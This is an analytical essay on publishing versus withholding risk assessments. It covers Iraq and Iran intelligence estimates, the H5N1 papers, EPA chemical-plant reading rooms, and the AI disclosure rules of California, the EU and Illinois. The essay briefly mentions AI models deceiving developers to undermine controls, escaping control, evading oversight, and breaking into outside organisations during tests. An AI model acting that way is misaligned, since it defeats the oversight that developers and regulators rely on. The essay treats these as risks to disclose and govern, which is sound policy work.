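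In July 2004 an official review led by Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service, examined the intelligence behind the dossier. It found that the committee's own assessments had warned ministers how limited the intelligence was, but that the dossier did not make these warnings clear enough, which the review called a serious weakness. It said the dossier's judgments went to the outer limits of the available intelligence, although not beyond them, and that readers may have thought the intelligence was fuller and firmer than it was.

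### The releases of 2006 and 2007

The next important release came from an estimate on global terrorism that the agencies completed in April 2006. It concluded that the jihadist movement was spreading and that the Iraq war had become a "cause celebre" for it. Parts of the estimate leaked to the press in September, and the White House declassified portions the same week, according to PBS NewsHour's *Declassified Report Details Key Judgments on Iraq War*. The public got official wording instead of fragments chosen by a leaker, but the government did not publish the analysis behind it.

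In January 2007, US intelligence agencies sent Congress an estimate on Iraq's prospects for stability and published its key judgments. They judged that security would continue to deteriorate without serious efforts to reverse existing conditions. With the judgments, they included several pages on the process and vocabulary of estimates. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence published "The Terrorist Threat to the US Homeland" that July and an updated set of judgments on Iraq in August.

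By now many people expected a public version of every important estimate, and McConnell wanted to end that expectation. On 24 October 2007 he issued guidance that key judgments should not be declassified and that drafters should not assume they would be. *DNI Discourages Declassification of Intel Estimates* (Aftergood, 2007) quotes his main reason, the danger that analysts who expect publication "will adopt less bold approaches". Robert Jervis, a political scientist who advised the CIA on declassification, agreed, and thought the writer of an executive summary would find it hard not to wonder how each sentence would read in the *New York Times*. Michael Tanji, an intelligence veteran who had contributed to several estimates, replied that public opinion was not a consideration.

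McConnell and Jervis offered only their own experience or judgment. But if they were right, publication can make both the summary and the full version worse, because officials also get a more cautious text.

### The Iran judgments of December 2007

McConnell's policy had its first major exception in less than six weeks. Congress had passed a law requiring a classified estimate on Iran, and an unclassified summary if that was consistent with protecting sources and methods. The previous estimate, in 2005, had no such summary (Carnegie Endowment, 2007), but officials had since made its conclusions public. In that estimate, the agencies had "high confidence" that Iran was determined to develop nuclear weapons.

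In the first half of 2007 the agencies obtained new intelligence that changed their view. They delayed the estimate, checked whether the information might be Iranian disinformation, and added an annex of alternative explanations. On 27 November the heads of the agencies met, decided not to publish the key judgments, and approved the text. Its first sentence contained the most important change, a high-confidence judgment that in fall 2003 "Tehran halted its nuclear weapons program". The president's briefing was the next day.

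Bush decided over the following weekend to publish. He had based his public statements and his diplomacy on the older view, and his staff expected a leak. Stephen Hadley, his national security adviser, thought that members of Congress would compare the new estimate with the old one and accuse the administration of withholding information. The key judgments came out on Monday 3 December. Thomas Fingar, who chaired the council at the time, says in *2007 Iran Nuclear NIE* that they took up three pages of a 140-page analysis.

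Most readers noticed only the first clause. A footnote explained that "nuclear weapons program" meant weapon design and secret uranium work, and excluded Iran's declared uranium enrichment. Enrichment was the main concern of US policy, because obtaining material for a bomb is slower and harder than designing one. The opening passage also stated that Iran was at least keeping open the option to develop nuclear weapons. Iran's president nevertheless declared a "great victory", and critics of Bush treated the estimate as proof that he had exaggerated the threat. Others complained that they could not assess the change of view. Phillips (2008), in *The Iran National Intelligence Estimate*, objected that the release excluded the evidence.

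McConnell later said at a press briefing that the drafters had written for officials who already knew the subject (Iran Watch, *Media Roundtable with National Intelligence Director Mike McConnell*, 2009). Once the president wanted the text published, McConnell felt "trapped", because if he clarified anything, the public version would differ from the classified one and he could be accused of manipulation. If he had expected publication, he said, he would have begun by explaining that a nuclear weapons programme needs fissile material, a warhead and a delivery system, and that Iran had halted only warhead design.

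The white paper misled readers because officials rewrote it badly, but the Iran key judgments were misleading even though they were published almost unchanged. Copying them faithfully protected the agencies from accusations of distortion, but it did not give the public the background knowledge that expert readers already had. The agencies' main finding held up, and intelligence chiefs repeated it for years. Treverton concludes that the judgments' authors should have anticipated the effect of the first clause, at least on Congress.

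### What changed in the drafting

By late 2007 the council had changed how it wrote key judgments, and the Iran release described several of the changes (Office of the Director of National Intelligence, 2007). Every estimate would now contain a box explaining phrases such as "we judge" and the difference between likelihood and confidence. Likelihood is how probable an event is, and confidence is how good the evidence for that judgment is. An analyst can judge an attack unlikely, but with low confidence, because few sources have reported on it. The council also began to explain why agencies disagreed and to display the disagreements prominently in the key judgments.

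Agencies also had to formally review the strengths, weaknesses and credibility of the sources they contributed. The council avoided producing another separate white paper, so that any published judgments would come from the estimate itself.

The reforms addressed the failures of 2002, and readers of the Iran judgments could see how confident the agencies were in each one. But the reforms did much less to help readers understand what the judgments were about. After the Iran release, McConnell told his staff to include enough context in key judgments that they would not mislead anyone if made public. Treverton recommends that drafters assume from the start that an estimate will be published, and that they state prominently what it leaves out. He cites a practice from the 1990s, when the council's vice chairman and a small staff wrote a "president's summary" outside the usual line-by-line negotiation.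 A similar arrangement could serve less specialised readers, though it would also let a few people introduce the kind of changes that spoiled the white paper.

Hadley proposed showing the importance of each judgment as well as its certainty. He suggested a pie chart of everything the government wanted to know about a subject, with larger slices for more important questions. Iran's uranium enrichment would have had a larger slice than its weapon design. Such a chart might have prevented much of the confusion in December 2007, but it would require analysts to judge what matters to policy, which they normally leave to policymakers.

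The government also became more reluctant to publish. The agencies revised their view of Iran in a new estimate in early 2011, but even its key judgments were still not public that December, according to the Congressional Research Service. Fingar agrees with Bush that the world needed to know about the 2007 change, but he thinks the episode strengthens the case for delaying the release of most assessments on controversial subjects. A delay lets analysts work under less political pressure, but citizens may then get the information only after the decision it bears on, as they did with the classified judgments on Iraq.

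### How far the comparison with AI holds

The drafting failures could easily recur in summaries of AI risk. A developer can drop "we judge that" from "we judge that the model falls below the threshold". Technical definitions cause the same problem as the Iranian footnote. When a developer reports that a model has not crossed its threshold for novel weapons, a specialist knows that this doesn't cover help with known weapons, but a member of the public may conclude that the model can't help with any weapons.

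However, intelligence agencies and AI developers keep different kinds of secrets. Agencies mainly protect their sources and collection methods. Even a level of confidence can be sensitive, because a foreign government may infer from a sudden rise that someone is informing on it. Developers protect methods of causing harm and their own commercial interests, and a margin of error rarely helps an attacker. They therefore usually have a weaker security excuse for leaving out uncertainty and dissent than the CIA had.

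Delayed release is also a less complete remedy with AI than with intelligence. An agency can often publish old intelligence once its sources are out of danger, but instructions for making a pathogen may stay dangerous for decades. After a delay, a developer could still release its judgments and the record of internal disagreement while keeping the instructions secret.

The commercial interest probably also changes the direction of the bias. In 2002, officials were suspected of exaggerating a threat to win support for a war, whereas a developer that sells the model it assesses has a reason to play down the danger. Many agencies also contribute to an intelligence estimate and have a legal way to record dissent, while a company writing its own risk report can decide alone whether to mention staff disagreement.

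Outsiders can check some claims about AI more easily than they could check the white paper on Iraq. When the paper appeared, UN weapons inspectors had been out of the country for almost four years, so few people could have tested its claims. Independent researchers can run their own experiments on any AI model sold to the public, but they normally get the version with safeguards, and a developer's most worrying results may come from a version without them.

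## Bird flu research and chemical plant risks as precedents

In two American cases outside intelligence, involving bird flu research and chemical plant accidents, the danger lay in technical detail, as it does with many AI findings. Government advisers wanted to give the full bird flu research only to selected readers, but nobody found a workable way to do it. The government still lets anyone read the full chemical plant files, but only a limited number of them and without making copies.

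### The H5N1 papers

H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the few people who caught it, but it did not spread between humans. In 2011 two research teams made altered forms of the virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists commonly use to study how flu spreads among people. Ron Fouchier of the Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands sent his team's paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin–Madison sent his to *Nature*. The US government had funded both projects.

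US officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the government on legitimate research that someone could misuse, to review the papers. The board could make recommendations but had no legal authority over publication, according to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* reports that in December 2011 the board voted unanimously against publishing either paper in full. It wanted the journals to publish the results without the details needed to repeat the experiments.

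The board later wrote in NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) that it had aimed to warn the world that H5N1 could cause a pandemic, and to make misuse less likely. Until then, scientists had not known whether the virus could evolve to spread between mammals. *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity* describes how certain authorised researchers would still see everything under the plan. The board's chair stressed that he did not want to shut out anyone with a legitimate need to know.

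Most of what was in the public summary was already known. Fouchier had announced his result at a conference in Malta that September, and journalists had reported it widely, including his remark that this was "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". The dispute was therefore about the details, which were hard to withhold because health officials might also use them, for example to recognise dangerous changes in viruses from wild birds.

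### Why nobody could share the restricted version

Someone has to run a restricted tier by choosing the readers, confirming who they are, sending them the text securely and responding if it leaks. Ken Berns, a member of the board, says in *One Study, Two Paths* that "no agency was willing to take it on", and that there was no good international way to get the details to the people who needed them.

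The lack of an international mechanism was a serious problem because many of the officials who might use the details worked in countries where H5N1 was circulating. If a US agency had drawn up the list of readers, it would have decided which foreign laboratories could see research that affected their own populations. One of the two papers also came from a Dutch laboratory. An American list would have been hard to reconcile with the board chair's statement, reported in *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*, that the United States did not intend to dominate what was essentially a global issue.

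The law was another obstacle. The board wrote that controlled access raised complex questions, "many of them legal issues", but did not specify the issues. Export control was probably one. Governments can require a licence before someone sends sensitive technical information abroad. US rules generally exempt published research, so details removed from a paper could become subject to export rules.

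Freedom of information law was probably another difficulty. The US Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request records from a federal agency, so an agency that kept the full papers to distribute them would have needed legal grounds to refuse requests for them. Congress had to create a special exemption for this reason in the chemical plant case.

### The reversal of March 2012

In February 2012 the World Health Organization held a meeting in Geneva on the two studies, where the researchers presented unpublished data and clarified some points. The meeting ended with a letter in which 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries called for full publication. The researchers then revised their papers, and the US government asked the board to review the new versions.

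The board met on 29 and 30 March and voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's revised paper in full. It voted 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific clarifications. It added the condition that no information be added to the paper that would enable someone to build a highly lethal virus that can spread through the air between mammals.

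The two sides disagreed about how dangerous Fouchier's altered virus was. The majority thought neither paper appeared to describe a virus that was both highly lethal and transmissible, so publication would not allow misuse in the near term. The minority thought Fouchier's virus appeared to be as harmful as the natural strain and that his paper was "immediately and directly enabling".

They also disagreed about the benefits. The majority expected the findings to help officials monitor flu in animals and choose strains for vaccines, and feared that other countries would see the United States as withholding useful health information. The minority replied that wild viruses might evolve differently from the laboratory ones, and that existing surveillance was too slow to catch a highly transmissible virus before it spread.

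Another explanation for the reversal, from Berns, is that the board's members had found they "couldn't make redaction work". This was probably part of the reason. Without a restricted version, a member who thought a paper moderately dangerous had to choose between publishing all of it and publishing nothing. But the six members who opposed publishing Fouchier's paper approved Kawaoka's at the same meeting, so they must also have been judging what each paper contained. The board had also received a classified briefing and unpublished data on the spread of the virus, and outsiders can't tell how much these affected the votes.

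*Nature*'s editor-in-chief told Scientific American that he would publish as soon as possible, "subject to any outstanding regulatory or legal issues" (*Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*). The US health secretary accepted the board's recommendations on 20 April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

Both sides of the board agreed that the government needed a secure way to share such findings with selected people, and the board expected to need it again very soon. The board also repeated an earlier warning against waiting until a manuscript is finished to start managing this kind of risk. By then the results exist, several people have copies, and the journals are waiting to publish them.

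### Worst-case accidents at chemical plants

The US Clean Air Act requires plants that handle large quantities of extremely hazardous chemicals to work out what a serious accident would do to their neighbours. Each plant sends its results to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), including the chemical, the quantity released, how far the danger would extend and how many people live within that distance. More than 15,000 plants had to do this.

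EPA originally planned to put everything online because it believed that people who knew about a local hazard would press the plant and their officials to reduce it. The FBI and others objected that anyone in the world could then search anonymously for targets. As the Department of Justice and EPA explain in *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements; Risk Management Programs Under the Clean Air Act* (2000), EPA left the accident scenarios off its website, but anyone could still have requested the electronic files under the Freedom of Information Act. In August 1999 the U.S. Congress blocked such requests with the *Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act*. The act gave the president a year to compare the risks and benefits of disclosure and write permanent rules.

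The evidence on both the benefits and the risks was limited. To estimate the benefits, EPA looked at an older programme that publishes plants' toxic emissions. Plants that the press had labelled the worst polluters later cut their emissions significantly more than other plants did. Some critics credited economic factors and other regulations, and EPA agreed that publicity was only one cause. On the risks, the Department of Justice could cite two recent plots that police had stopped, but no successful attack on an American plant. The two agencies said they had too little data to estimate how many deaths any option would prevent or cause. They decided against full online access partly because it would help attackers at once, while improvements in safety would take time.

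### The rules of the reading rooms

The rules, now in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Distribution of Off-Site Consequence Analysis Information* (2000), require at least 50 reading rooms across the country. Anyone may read the files of up to ten plants a month, anywhere in the United States. Visitors must show government-issued photo identification, sign in, and certify that they have not exceeded the limit. Those who prove that they live or work locally may also read the files of every plant in their emergency planning district, and of plants outside the district whose accidents could reach it. Visitors may take notes but may not photocopy or remove the files.

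The agencies chose ten because 82% of the counties with such plants had ten or fewer. They allowed notes because people who had to rely on memory would get much less out of a visit. Some critics warned that readers would post their notes online, but the agencies replied that handwritten notes take a long time to turn into a database and carry less authority than government documents. They refused to mail copies to people's homes because anyone could scan the pages and put them on the internet. They also hoped that the identification requirement would deter criminals.

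At ten plants a month, one person would need 125 years to read the files of 15,000 plants, but a group of 125 people could do it in a year. The 1999 law let the agencies limit individuals but not organisations. Staff at each room check its sign-in sheets, but the agencies decided not to set up a national database of visitors. The main deterrent to visiting several rooms in a month is the penalty for a false certification.

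The rules restrict the files much more tightly than the individual facts in them. Local officials may tell residents any of the figures, orally or in writing, as long as they don't hand over that part of the plan or EPA's database. A company may publish its own scenarios, and by 2000 about 1,000 plants had told EPA they had done so. EPA also runs a service where people can check whether an accident at one or more plants could affect a particular address. The government mainly wants to prevent anyone from assembling a complete, searchable collection. Officials who wilfully break the rules face fines of up to $1 million a year, but not prison.

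The scheme also limits some access to certain groups. Government officials can get the electronic data for their work. The law required EPA to create a similar arrangement for qualified researchers, including those from industry and public interest groups, who may not pass the data on.

### How many people use them

The rules were still in force in August 2026, and EPA's *Federal Reading Rooms for Risk Management Plans (RMP)*, updated in November 2025, lists rooms in most states. Few people visit them. EPA's 2025 filing, *Distribution of Off-Site Consequence Analysis Information*, reports 36 visits to the agency's own rooms from 2022 to 2024, or 12 a year. It has no separate count for the Department of Justice, which runs the rest of the 55 rooms. For an earlier filing, EPA asked several state and local agencies that can also show people the files, and none had recorded a visit. EPA estimates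 that people use the address service about 322 times a year.

Visits were already falling before the pandemic. EPA attributes much of the decline to a public website that carries data from the plants' plans. Inconvenience is probably another cause, since nearly all the reading rooms require an appointment and visitors have to name the plants they want to read about several days ahead. Primatech, a consultancy, reports that EPA has concluded that reading rooms are not a realistic way for the public to get information about the plants.

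EPA originally argued that easy access to the data would create public pressure, which would lead to safer plants. Twelve visits a year are very unlikely to create much pressure, unless the visitors include journalists or campaigners who pass on what they learn. Nobody can say whether the scheme has prevented an attack, because nobody knows how many attackers would have used the data.

### Restricting the reader or the quantity

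Restricting access to approved readers suits a text that is dangerous even in short excerpts. A reading room would have given the H5N1 papers little protection, because a visitor could copy a short technical passage into a notebook. Approved readers also get the whole text, which they need to check it or act on it. However, someone has to vet every reader, and a single leak can defeat the restriction.

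Limiting how much each person can read suits a large collection whose parts do little harm separately. The full database would help an attacker find the plant in the country where an attack would do the most harm, whereas one plant's file describes only one target. Nobody has to judge whether a reader deserves access, so the industry's critics can read the files as easily as its supporters. Vetting everyone who lives near a chemical plant would be impossible anyway.

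This protection depends on how much work it takes to assemble the information. In 2000 the agencies acknowledged that outsiders could calculate similar accident scenarios from public sources, but thought doing so would take significant effort and know-how. AI systems can now do much of that kind of work, so a limit of ten files a month probably protects the data less than it did then.

### Which AI findings each design could suit

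Details that alone would help someone cause serious harm need to be restricted to specific people. Examples include DNA sequences that get past screening, a reliable method of defeating a model's safeguards, and the nuclear risk list that Anthropic's team read. A reading room would be unsuitable for any of these, even if each visitor could see only one page.

AI developers are in a better position than the biosecurity board was. A developer normally controls the only copies of its test results, and government institutes that can receive them already exist. The developer can also agree before a test who will see a dangerous result and on what legal terms, which would avoid the rush of 2012. Sharing across borders is still difficult. If a model learns to evade DNA screening, DNA companies in many countries will need the details, and a scheme limited to one government's contacts will leave some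 of those companies unprotected.

Reading rooms could work for large sets of records that are individually fairly harmless, such as transcripts of models misbehaving in tests or incident reports without users' personal data. They could also hold the safer questions from a test, since developers with the full set could train their models to pass it. Another use could be for detailed scores by subject, which together might show an attacker where a model is most useful.

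A small sample can show whether a public summary is faithful. Suppose a developer has 1,000 transcripts, and its summary leaves out a kind of misbehaviour that occurs in 200 of them. Someone who reads ten transcripts at random has about an 89% chance of seeing at least one example (1 − 0.8¹⁰). If the misbehaviour occurs in only ten transcripts, the chance falls to about 10% (1 − 0.99¹⁰). More readers would find more of the rare cases, but they could also pool their notes, and 100 readers who each saw ten random transcripts would together have seen about 63% of the collection. The transcripts must be chosen at random or by the reader, because a developer that picked them could leave out the embarrassing ones.

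EPA's address service suggests a third approach, which is to answer questions about the data without showing it. A DNA company could ask whether a model had defeated the company's screening method and get a yes or no. The developer would have to confirm that the question came from that company, since an attacker would also want to know which screens fail.

An AI reading room would also have to be much easier to use than the chemical ones. The 1999 law required EPA to set up a central database that the public could read but not copy, which could have spared people a trip to a reading room. More than 25 years later, the regulations still only authorise EPA to create it. Readers could photograph their screens, so a similar database for AI records would be safest for material that could leak without much harm.

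## Laws that give regulators more than the public

In 2012 the US government had no workable way to send the full H5N1 papers to selected readers. California, Illinois and the European Union have since passed laws that give officials more information about AI risks than the public. The EU's arrangements give officials a nearly complete account of a model's risks, while California's officials get mostly summaries and the developer keeps the full version.

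### One document under California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties fall on large developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. It deals with catastrophic risks, meaning foreseeable risks that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion of damage. Only certain kinds of incident count, such as those involving expert-level help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human supervision, or a model's escape from its developer's control.

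A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks in general. It must also publish a transparency report on each new or substantially modified model, no later than the model's release. The report must summarise the developer's assessments of these risks, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. A system card can serve as the report if it includes all of this.

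SB 53 allows a developer to redact its transparency report only if the redaction is necessary to protect trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with federal or state law. A developer that wants to cut two paragraphs about how it protects its model's weights from theft would most obviously cite cybersecurity. In the published version, it must describe the character of the redaction and justify it, "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction". A note such as "details of access controls, removed because they would help an intruder" would probably be enough, and it could be vaguer if the subject itself is sensitive. The developer must keep the removed text for five years.

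SB 53 doesn't require anyone outside the company to review redactions, and it gives no official the right to see the unredacted report on request. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have let the state's Attorney General request unredacted copies, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the new bill, *SB 53* (2025). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. In the part of his veto message that the committee quotes, he criticises the bill's focus on the largest models and doesn't mention this power. Under SB 53, the Attorney General could presumably demand the removed text in a lawsuit, but would first need some reason to suspect that the redaction was improper.

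An employee could supply that reason. SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of serious incidents if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law and tell the Attorney General. These employees are also the most likely to know what a redaction hides. Late amendments removed contractors from this protection, so it doesn't cover an outside tester who notices that a developer has cut an unwelcome result.

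The redaction rules also have a large gap, because SB 53 requires only summaries of the risk assessments. A developer that leaves a bad result out of a summary hasn't redacted anything, so it probably doesn't have to mark the omission, justify it or keep the missing text. The main protection against this is a ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. In the earlier example of a trial with 40 novices, the developer could report "no statistically significant effect" and argue that this was honest and reasonable, although readers would not learn how little the trial could show.

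### What goes only to the Office of Emergency Services

California's Office of Emergency Services (OES), which normally prepares for disasters such as earthquakes and wildfires, receives two kinds of document that developers don't have to publish.

Under SB 53, a large developer must send OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, which means the developer's own use of a model, for example to write code or do research. It sends these summaries every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses and communicates to OES. OES must restrict them to staff with a specific need to know. OES is therefore part of the restricted tier, but it receives only a summary, and the developer decides what goes in it. SB 53 gives OES no express power to ask for the full assessment.

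These summaries could be the only official record of a company's most capable model. A developer must issue a transparency report only when it makes a model available to others, so a model kept for its own staff never needs one. The public framework must explain how the developer manages the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight, but it doesn't have to give results for any particular model.

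The other document is a critical safety incident report, which a developer must send to OES within 15 days of discovering the incident. The report gives the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. If people are at imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must also alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can report incidents too, although OES doesn't have to review their reports.

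The definition of an incident is narrow. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. Deception by a model counts without any injury, but only if it was aimed at undermining the developer's controls, the risk of catastrophe rose materially, and the developer was not running a test designed to provoke such behaviour. The break-ins by Anthropic's models at three outside organisations during tests would probably not have qualified on their own. The Assembly committee records that late amendments limited several categories to events that actually cause harm.

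Both documents are exempt from the California Public Records Act, under which people can normally request government records. California's constitution requires lawmakers to justify such an exemption, and they said the documents may contain information that could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident. This is a good reason to withhold some passages but a weaker one to exempt every document completely, since some may contain nothing dangerous.

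SB 53 gives elected representatives more access to incident reports than to the summaries on internal use. OES or the Attorney General may pass incident reports to state legislators, the governor, state agencies or the federal government, after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets and security. The law has no similar provision for the summaries.

From 1 January 2027, OES must also produce an annual report with anonymised, combined information about the incidents it has reviewed. The report must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. According to the committee's analysis, OES will publish the report, but the final law only requires OES to send it to the Legislature and the governor. It will probably become public anyway, because the list of exempt records doesn't include it. But few companies are large enough to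 train frontier models, so OES may have to remove most of the detail to keep readers from working out which company had an incident. The report also doesn't have to cover the assessments of internal use.

OES could also lose some of its access. It may designate a federal law or guidance document with equivalent or stricter incident-reporting rules, and developers can then follow those rules instead, even if they don't require any report to California. SB 53 also doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body, which could affect companies that take part in classified testing.

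### How the internal-use assessments became confidential

An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required developers to publish their assessments of internal use. The Assembly committee analysed the bill on 11 September 2025, less than a week after its last major amendments, and listed the changes lawmakers had made "to address opposition concerns". Under one of these changes, developers send OES confidential summaries of the assessments instead of publishing them. The amendments also dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

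The change withheld information about a stage of development that the committee considered especially important. The committee wrote that the most serious risks may emerge well before a company releases a model, whereas transparency reports cover only released models. It also cited an expert group that Newsom had set up after his veto. The group had argued that outsiders need access to companies' internal research on risk, comparing AI developers with tobacco companies, which hid what they knew about smoking and lung cancer.

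After the amendments, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations still objected that quarterly reports were unnecessary and that criminals or foreign governments might steal them from OES. The worry about theft is reasonable, because an office that holds every large developer's confidential summaries is an attractive target. To support it, the business groups quoted a passage in which the expert group recommends care with specific details of concrete vulnerabilities. But in the same passage, the experts wrote that developers can publish general details of a model's risks without undermining security. A short public summary of the risks of internal use would fit that advice, but the amendments removed even that summary.

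The business groups also argued that making developers justify redactions was less effective than exempting confidential information from disclosure. An exemption would save developers some work and avoid disputes about borderline passages. But readers would no longer know that anything was missing, so nobody could ask about it.

Anthropic supported the final version of SB 53 and told the committee that many frontier developers already did most of what the bill required. It argued that without a law, competition might tempt companies to disclose less. If so, the law's main effect may be to stop companies from publishing less than they did in 2025, and developers who publish more, as Anthropic does in its risk reports, do so voluntarily.

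### The European model report

The EU's AI Act is binding, and the details are in a Code of Practice that developers may sign to show that they comply. Zacherl's *Code of Practice* (2025), an unofficial website, reproduces the final text of July 2025. The code's chapter on safety and security is relevant only to the few companies whose models pose systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale risks that come with the most advanced capabilities.

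Before a signatory puts such a model on the EU market, it writes a Model Report for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The report contains a detailed justification for accepting the risks and the conditions under which that justification would fail. It also includes all the test results relevant to understanding the risks, along with how the developer ran and scored each test and how it tried to bring out the model's full abilities. The developer must explain its uncertainties and assumptions, describe the limits of its safeguards, and compare the risks with and without them. It also outlines its plans for the next six months. Authors usually cut details like these from public summaries.

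The AI Office also gets some of the raw evidence. For each relevant test, the developer must supply at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs, and more if the office asks. A sample this small will probably miss rare misbehaviour. If a model misbehaves in 1% of runs, five samples have about a 5% chance of including an example, and the office would need around 230 to raise the chance to 90%. The right to ask for more samples is therefore important, but officials have to decide to use it.

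Signatories must give the AI Office this report without redactions, unless national security laws that apply to them require some. An American company could therefore withhold a result that the US government had classified, but not one that was only a trade secret. A company that the AI Office believes is acting in good faith may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it immediately sends an interim version with its reasons for proceeding. A company normally updates the report for its most capable models every six months.

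The AI Office can also ask for further records, including a detailed description of the model's architecture, which the developer must keep for at least ten years. A recital in the European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies the AI Act's confidentiality rules to what the office receives. A developer that has signed the Code and sells the same model in the EU and California may therefore give officials in Brussels much more information than officials in California, even if it is based there.

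Incident reports show a similar difference. Under the Code, a developer must report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model within five days of learning that the model was involved, even if nobody was hurt. The full report includes an analysis of the root cause and of any safeguards that failed. The developer may redact it only to comply with other EU law. However, the Code's section on incidents doesn't require anyone to publish information from these reports, so it gives Europeans no equivalent of California's annual report.

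### When Europeans get a summary

The Code gives the public less information than it gives the AI Office. Signatories publish a summarised version of a Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". Publication has to help control the risk, and citizens' interest in knowing about it is not a separate reason to publish. For example, publication might be necessary if a model could defeat DNA screening, because DNA companies would need to know. A developer might argue that telling the AI Office was enough if only the developer could reduce the risk.

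The Code doesn't specify who decides whether a summary is necessary, so the developer presumably decides first. A developer is also exempt if it can show that the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model that meets the Code's criteria. SB 53 has no such exemption and requires a large developer to publish a transparency report whenever it releases a new frontier model.

When a developer does publish a summary, it describes the results and safeguards at a high level. The developer may remove material to protect sensitive commercial information or to avoid making its safety or security measures less effective. The Code, as reproduced by Zacherl, doesn't require the developer to mark or explain what it removed. Californians can therefore learn more than Europeans about where a published document has gaps.

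The AI Office has the full report and can compare it with the summary. The Senate Intelligence Committee made the same kind of comparison for the Iraq white paper nearly two years after the paper came out, but the AI Office could do it as soon as a summary was published. The Code doesn't require the office to make this comparison or to say publicly whether a summary is faithful.

### Illinois adds an auditor

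The governor signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. The act keeps California's grounds for redaction, the duty to describe and justify each redaction, and the five-year retention period, but it gives one more reader access to the full text. It takes effect in January 2027 and is the first state law to require third-party audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

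From 2028, each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor sees the unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the act. The developer may require the auditor to read the material on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking, much as in the reading rooms for chemical plant files. The audit covers compliance with the act's whole section on publication, including its limits on redaction. An auditor who finds that a developer redacted a passage only because it was embarrassing should therefore report a violation if it is material.

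But the developer can then redact the audit report. It has 30 days to publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy, which it also sends to the state's emergency agency and the Attorney General. If they ask for access, the developer can still redact on the usual grounds, so the private auditor can see more than the state. The developer can't lawfully remove a criticism just because it is unwelcome, but it could claim that the criticism reveals a trade secret, and the act doesn't assign anyone to check that claim.

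The developer also chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the audit's result. These rules prevent the most obvious conflicts of interest, but an auditor who hopes for next year's contract still has a reason to avoid offending the developer.

New York has a similar law, the RAISE Act. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the laws of California, New York and Illinois "substantially harmonized". But California's law doesn't require an audit and Illinois's does, so the description doesn't show that New York's rules on redaction and access match those of either state.

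### The grounds for cutting compared

The table compares the main documents. In the rows for California and Illinois, "the five grounds" are trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety, national security, and compliance with other law.

| Document | Public version | Regulator's version | Permitted grounds for cuts | Who checks the cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California: framework and transparency report | Published text, with redactions described and justified | Same as the public version | The five grounds | No assigned reviewer, but the Attorney General can sue |
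| California: assessment of internal use | None | Summary sent to OES, by default every three months | None listed, because the developer writes a summary | No assigned reviewer |
| California: incident report | Combined, anonymised information in an annual report to lawmakers from 2027 | Short report to OES | For the annual report, the five grounds | OES makes the cuts itself |
| EU: Model Report | Summary, if necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk | Full report | For the public, protecting safeguards and sensitive commercial information; for the AI Office, national security law only | The AI Office can compare the versions but has no stated duty to |
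| Illinois: audit report, from 2028 | Summary and redacted report | Redacted report | The five grounds | No assigned reviewer, but the auditor knows the original |

Neither California nor the EU accepts embarrassment as a ground for withholding information, but commercial grounds can cover some embarrassing information. The EU's wording is probably looser. California protects trade secrets, which are normally valuable because competitors don't know them, so a poor score on a safety test would rarely qualify. The EU protects "sensitive commercial information", which could arguably include the same score, because customers might buy less if they knew it. A developer under California's SB 53 must also show that a redaction is "necessary", which should rule out cutting a whole page to hide one sentence.

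California's public safety ground for withholding information is broader than any on the EU's list. It clearly covers an information hazard such as a DNA sequence that escapes screening. Under the EU's Code, a developer would have to argue that publishing the sequence would undermine its safeguards. This should make little difference in practice, since a high-level description would never include the sequence.

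Members of the public have little power to challenge a redaction under either state law. In both states, only the Attorney General can sue for the civil penalties that apply to these documents. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to be liable. Illinois has the same maximum for a first violation and raises it to $3 million for later ones. California also requires smaller frontier developers to describe and justify their redactions, but the penalty applies only to large ones.

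## Developers' redacted risk reports and their outside readers

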